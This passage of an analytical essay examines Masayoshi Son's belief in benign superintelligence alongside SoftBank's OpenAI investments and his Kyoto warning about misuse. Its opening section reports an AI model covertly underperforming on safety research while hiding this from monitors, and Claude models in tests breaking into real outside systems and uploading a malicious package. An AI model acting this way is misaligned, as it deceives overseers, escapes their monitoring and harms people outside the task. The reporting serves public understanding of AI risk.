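Newer models have not always behaved better than older ones. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it safety research. OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as making AI more capable. It did not disclose that it was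 doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The drop in performance coincided with signs of ethical doubt in the model. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. So the model may have had something like the scruples Son wants, without being honest about them. A machine that quietly acts on its own idea of what is good for people is hard to correct when that idea is wrong.

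Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a different failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models were among the most capable in the world and, like the car on Son's slide, showed no malice.

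None of these systems is a superintelligence, and the tests are designed to find failures, so they provide little evidence of how often models misbehave in everyday work. The results are still evidence against the idea that only a foolish AI would be uncaring. Developers have reduced particular kinds of bad behaviour, sometimes dramatically, but more capable models have not reliably behaved better.

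### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, shares Son's hope but is far more worried. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive would not work, because they would find ways round any restraint. He proposed giving them "maternal instincts" instead, saying that the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

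A mother and baby are a better comparison than Son's goldfish, because a baby has real power over its mother. Its crying is hard for her to ignore and, unlike a goldfish's owner, she usually wants it to grow up and become independent. The comparison also shows why kindness need not follow from intelligence. Female earwigs, whose brains are far smaller than a fish's, guard their eggs and clean mould off them. Natural selection produced such care over a very long time, because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants. No comparable process acts on machines unless developers create one.

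Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told CNN that the proposal was the wrong way to frame the matter, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection also applies to Son's comparison of people to pets, because owners make decisions for their pets, just as even a devoted mother does for her child. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic and suggested giving AI two basic drives, empathy and submission to humans, though Hinton doubts that submission would last.

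Hinton admitted he did not know how to build maternal instincts into a machine, and urged researchers to work on it because he thought people would otherwise be replaced. Fourteen months later, Son said on the Blackstone podcast that progress in AI would itself solve the problem.

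## SoftBank's investments and Son's 2026 warning about misuse

Son has a large financial interest in that progress. SoftBank has invested more in OpenAI than any other investor and is borrowing heavily to pay for the data centres, chips and robots that Son thinks superintelligence will need. He therefore has a reason to want people to feel calm about AI, though that does not make his reassurance insincere or wrong.

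### What SoftBank has at stake

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in 2024. By the end of March 2026 it had invested $34.6 billion and had decided to add another $30 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *主要な子会社および関連会社* (2026), part of its Japanese annual report. That month it arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, mainly to pay for the new shares. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower plans to repay or replace with longer-term debt.

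SoftBank paid the last $10 billion in October, bringing its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its share of the company to about 13%. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this payment came from the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. High-yield bonds pay more interest because lenders see a greater risk of default.

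OpenAI covers one of the four areas in which Son wants SoftBank to lead. The others are chips, data centres and robots. He compares them to the corners of an Othello board, where a player who takes the corners can quickly turn the game around.

| Holding or project | SoftBank's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 13%, for $64.6 billion |
| Arm | 86.7% of the voting rights in March |
| ABB's robotics business | Purchase announced in October 2025, due to close in late 2026 |
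| Ohio | Plan for a 10-gigawatt data centre and 10 gigawatts of power generation |
| France | Plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres |
| Texas | 1.2-gigawatt data centre under construction for OpenAI |

A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so the Ohio data centre alone could use the output of ten.

Son judges SoftBank by its net asset value (NAV), the value of its shareholdings minus its net debt. In his June letter to investors, the *CEO Message* (2026), he put NAV at ¥74 trillion and set a target of ¥1 quadrillion (about $6.2 trillion at the exchange rate he used) by 2042. To reach it, NAV would have to grow nearly 18% a year for 16 years. By his figures, it grew faster than that over the previous 16, though from a much smaller base. Investors were less confident and valued SoftBank at ¥37 trillion, half its NAV.

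SoftBank's profits now rise and fall with AI. It made a profit of ¥5 trillion in the year to March 2026, largely because the estimated value of its OpenAI shares went up, according to Kaohoon International's *SoftBank's Annual Profit Soars to JPY5 Trillion on OpenAI Investment Gains*. It then lost ¥1.115 trillion (about $7 billion) in the three months to September, although analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026).

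The loss included $3.7 billion that SoftBank recorded after changing its plans for power equipment at American data centres. Goto, the finance chief, said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Kageyama (2026) reported in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that SoftBank's shares had lost about a third of their value over the year.

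A long slump in AI shares would also hurt SoftBank because it has borrowed against shares such as those in Arm. If their price falls, it may have to give its lenders more cash or repay them early, according to SoftBank Group's *Risk Factors* (November 2026). SoftBank therefore depends on investors staying confident about AI.

### Does the money explain the belief?

Son was talking about coexistence with machines in 2010 and friendly robots in 2015, before he bought Arm in 2016 and long before he invested in OpenAI. He also gave his forecast of machine intelligence as his reason for buying Arm. This suggests that his belief in friendly machines led him to invest in them, rather than the reverse.

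But a financial interest can keep someone from giving up a belief they already hold, and each new investment gave Son more to lose by changing his mind. His public tone has not closely followed the size of the OpenAI stake. He was most worried in June 2023 and much calmer in June 2024, a few months before the first OpenAI investment. He gave his sternest warning in three years in October 2026, the month SoftBank finished paying for its latest shares. Arm complicates this comparison. SoftBank listed it in September 2023, and its share price had roughly tripled by the June 2024 meeting, so Son was already gaining a great deal from enthusiasm about AI when his worry faded.

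Son addresses many of his remarks about superintelligence to SoftBank shareholders. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) reports that he told them at the June 2026 meeting, "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble." Constellation Research quotes him telling doubters at the same meeting, "You may start being skeptical, but stop."

Earlier that month he had said the AI revolution was probably 50 times bigger than the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. According to *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy"* (Tangermann, 2026), he did not rule out a crash. He pointed out that electronics and car shares crashed in 1929 but both industries then grew for many years. In his letter he gave Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of what early internet investors could have bought. Those companies succeeded,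 but many other internet companies of the time went bankrupt, and SoftBank's own shares lost more than 90% of their value after the boom ended in 2000.

"Blasphemy" is a strange word for a disagreement about prices, since someone could expect superintelligence by 2028 and still think that investors are paying too much for AI companies today. Son promises his shareholders that AI will be both enormously powerful and safe. They need it to be powerful, and they also need it to seem safe enough that governments will let companies build it.

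Son denies that money is his aim. He writes in the letter that his father told him to live to make people happy and would scold him if he were only pursuing money. He may well mean it, but sincere people can be wrong about risk, and his motives do not determine whether his arguments are sound.

### What an investor's own losses leave out

With $64.6 billion at stake, SoftBank has reason to be careful about ordinary failures. It paid for its own haste over the power equipment, and it would lose money if a faulty product drove away OpenAI's customers. That incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe, because an investor can lose only what it put in, while the harm falls on everyone.

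An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An investor puts $10 billion into a company that can build its next AI system quickly or carefully. If all goes well, the quick way earns the investor $50 billion and the careful way earns $30 billion. The quick way has a 5% chance of a disaster that wipes out the investor's stake and does $2 trillion of damage to other people, compared with 0.5% for the careful way.

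| Average result (invented figures) | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's gain | $47 billion | $29.8 billion |
| Damage to other people | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Gain minus damage | −$53 billion | $19.8 billion |

The investor makes more money on average by hurrying, even though the damage to others is more than twice its gain. A 5% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, which is much less than the extra profit.

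The example leaves out what other people would gain from the system. Son would probably say these gains matter most, since a year's delay in curing cancer would mean millions more deaths. Counting them could change which option is better for the world. But the investor's profit doesn't include the lives saved or most of the damage, so the size of its stake is a poor guide to whether it has chosen well.

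Human extinction is a special case, because Son would die along with everyone else. That gives him a strong reason to be careful, but he would have the same reason if he owned no shares.

### What SoftBank tells investors about AI risk

In its November list of risks, SoftBank gives examples of what could reduce the value of its OpenAI investment, including that OpenAI "may slow or stop development in order to ensure safety". The June edition, in SoftBank Group's annual report, has nearly the same examples but not this one, so the company added it during the five months between them. In both editions, SoftBank also warns that OpenAI may put its public-benefit mission ahead of shareholder value, which could conflict with SoftBank's interests.

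The new wording of the warning confirms that caution at OpenAI could cost SoftBank money, but it does not prove that SoftBank would press OpenAI to hurry. A company has to tell investors what might lower the value of their shares, and a pause for safety might do that. SoftBank Group adds that as a minority shareholder it has only limited influence over OpenAI's decisions, although Son said in October that SoftBank is not a passive investor in the companies it backs.

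The other AI risks on the list are familiar business problems. Attackers could use AI to break into computers at SoftBank or its companies. Investors could decide that SoftBank has not done enough about "Responsible AI", and the way people use Arm's products with AI could damage Arm's reputation. The list does not include the risk that a superintelligence might harm people in pursuit of its own aims, although SoftBank describes its investments as "essential to the realization of Artificial Super Intelligence".

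The company's chief risk officer also focuses on financial risk. In *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)*, Ichimura (2026) calls AI a highly uncertain area for investment and says his office pays particular attention to financing and market changes.

These documents are for investors, and SoftBank says the list is incomplete, so they can't be expected to describe the dangers to humanity in full. Still, a catastrophe would harm shareholders too, and Son had acknowledged the danger in 2023 only when shareholders asked him.

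### The Kyoto speech

In a speech in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, Son warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He was speaking at a side event of the Science and Technology in Society forum, an international meeting on science policy. He said that "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human" and that countries had to build trust to control the threat. Constantin takes these remarks from Bloomberg, which called them uncharacteristic.

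Son called for international control of AI at an event about getting more out of the technology. He shared the stage with Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and was there to launch a declaration, endorsed by 17 countries, on using AI to speed up scientific research. The declaration describes a future in which robotic laboratories run hundreds of experiments at once.

Much of Son's own speech was also optimistic. 卜 reports in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告* that Son expected AI to enter a third stage in 2027. After powering chatbots, and then agents that browse the web and write code, AI would begin to help robots and other devices act in the physical world. Son also repeated his forecast for AI's share of the world economy in 2040, now putting it at $46 trillion, and said this was only the beginning.

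The speech followed months of security breaches by AI models. IT之家's *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告，呼吁各国携手应对威胁* (2026) reports that models went beyond their authority in some of these breaches. For example, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Nobody with bad intentions was directing them, so "the wrong hands" poorly describes what went wrong.

Son's warning departed less from his earlier statements than Bloomberg suggested. In Barcelona in 2017, he named misuse as the danger, and in 2023 he used almost the same words about AI in the wrong hands. He also accepted that year that the machines themselves might turn on people. According to the reports from Kyoto, he spoke of a greater threat from powerful AI models, which could include that risk, but misuse is the only danger he spelled out.

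Son seems to have changed his mind about who might misuse the technology. An undated first-person article in Asia Business Outlook, apparently by Son, argues that developing superintelligence would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, "far beyond the reach of most bad actors". That cost might stop a criminal gang from building a superintelligence, but it would not stop a rich government, and a gang could steal a finished model or misuse one that somebody else had paid for.

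The bigger change is that Son now wants AI to be controlled, when ten months earlier he had told South Korea's president to give up the idea of controlling it. The two positions are compatible if governments control who may use a superintelligence but nobody controls the machine itself. People's safety would then depend on the machine's own aims, which Son did not address in his Kyoto warning. A superintelligence with aims its makers never intended would be dangerous no matter who used it, including OpenAI.

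The warning also fits SoftBank's interests. If the main danger is who owns superintelligence, the remedy is to keep it with responsible owners, and SoftBank has a large stake in a company that hopes to be one. There would be a stronger case for delaying superintelligence if the main danger were the machine's own aims. This does not show that Son chose his words to protect SoftBank's investment, but he could give this warning without questioning that investment.

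### Full speed, with rules

That same month, on the Blackstone podcast, Son rejected any delay. He told the host, Christine Anderson, that AI should develop as cars did, with rules and good manners. People agreed not to drink and drive, to stop at red lights and to keep to one side of the road. Similarly, he said, people should not use AI for cyberattacks, and should use technology to defend against them. Wallstreetcn gives his words in Chinese translation, so his exact English wording is uncertain.

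On the podcast, Son called on developers to teach AI agents right from wrong. This shows that he had not forgotten the danger he left out of his Kyoto warning, but he treated it as a matter of good teaching. He wanted developers to go all out, with good intentions.

The history of cars partly supports him. In the United States, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, compared with fewer than 1.5 a century later. Laws, better roads and safer cars all helped, and nobody had to stop making cars. But people learned many of the safety lessons from crashes, which was possible because each crash killed only a few people. A superintelligence might cause a disaster too large to recover from, so its makers would need to have the important rules working beforehand.

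Traffic laws also apply to drivers, who can understand them and usually fear the penalties. A rule for an AI agent has to change how the agent behaves, and developers have had mixed results with this so far. Some traffic laws exist to slow cars down. When Son backed AI regulation in 2023, he compared it to speed limits as well as traffic lights, but he did not include speed limits among the rules he listed on the podcast.

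His two October positions are compatible in principle, because countries can negotiate while companies keep building. But his June forecast that superintelligence will arrive in about 2028 leaves little time for negotiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Slower development would give governments more time to build the trust that Son called for in Kyoto.
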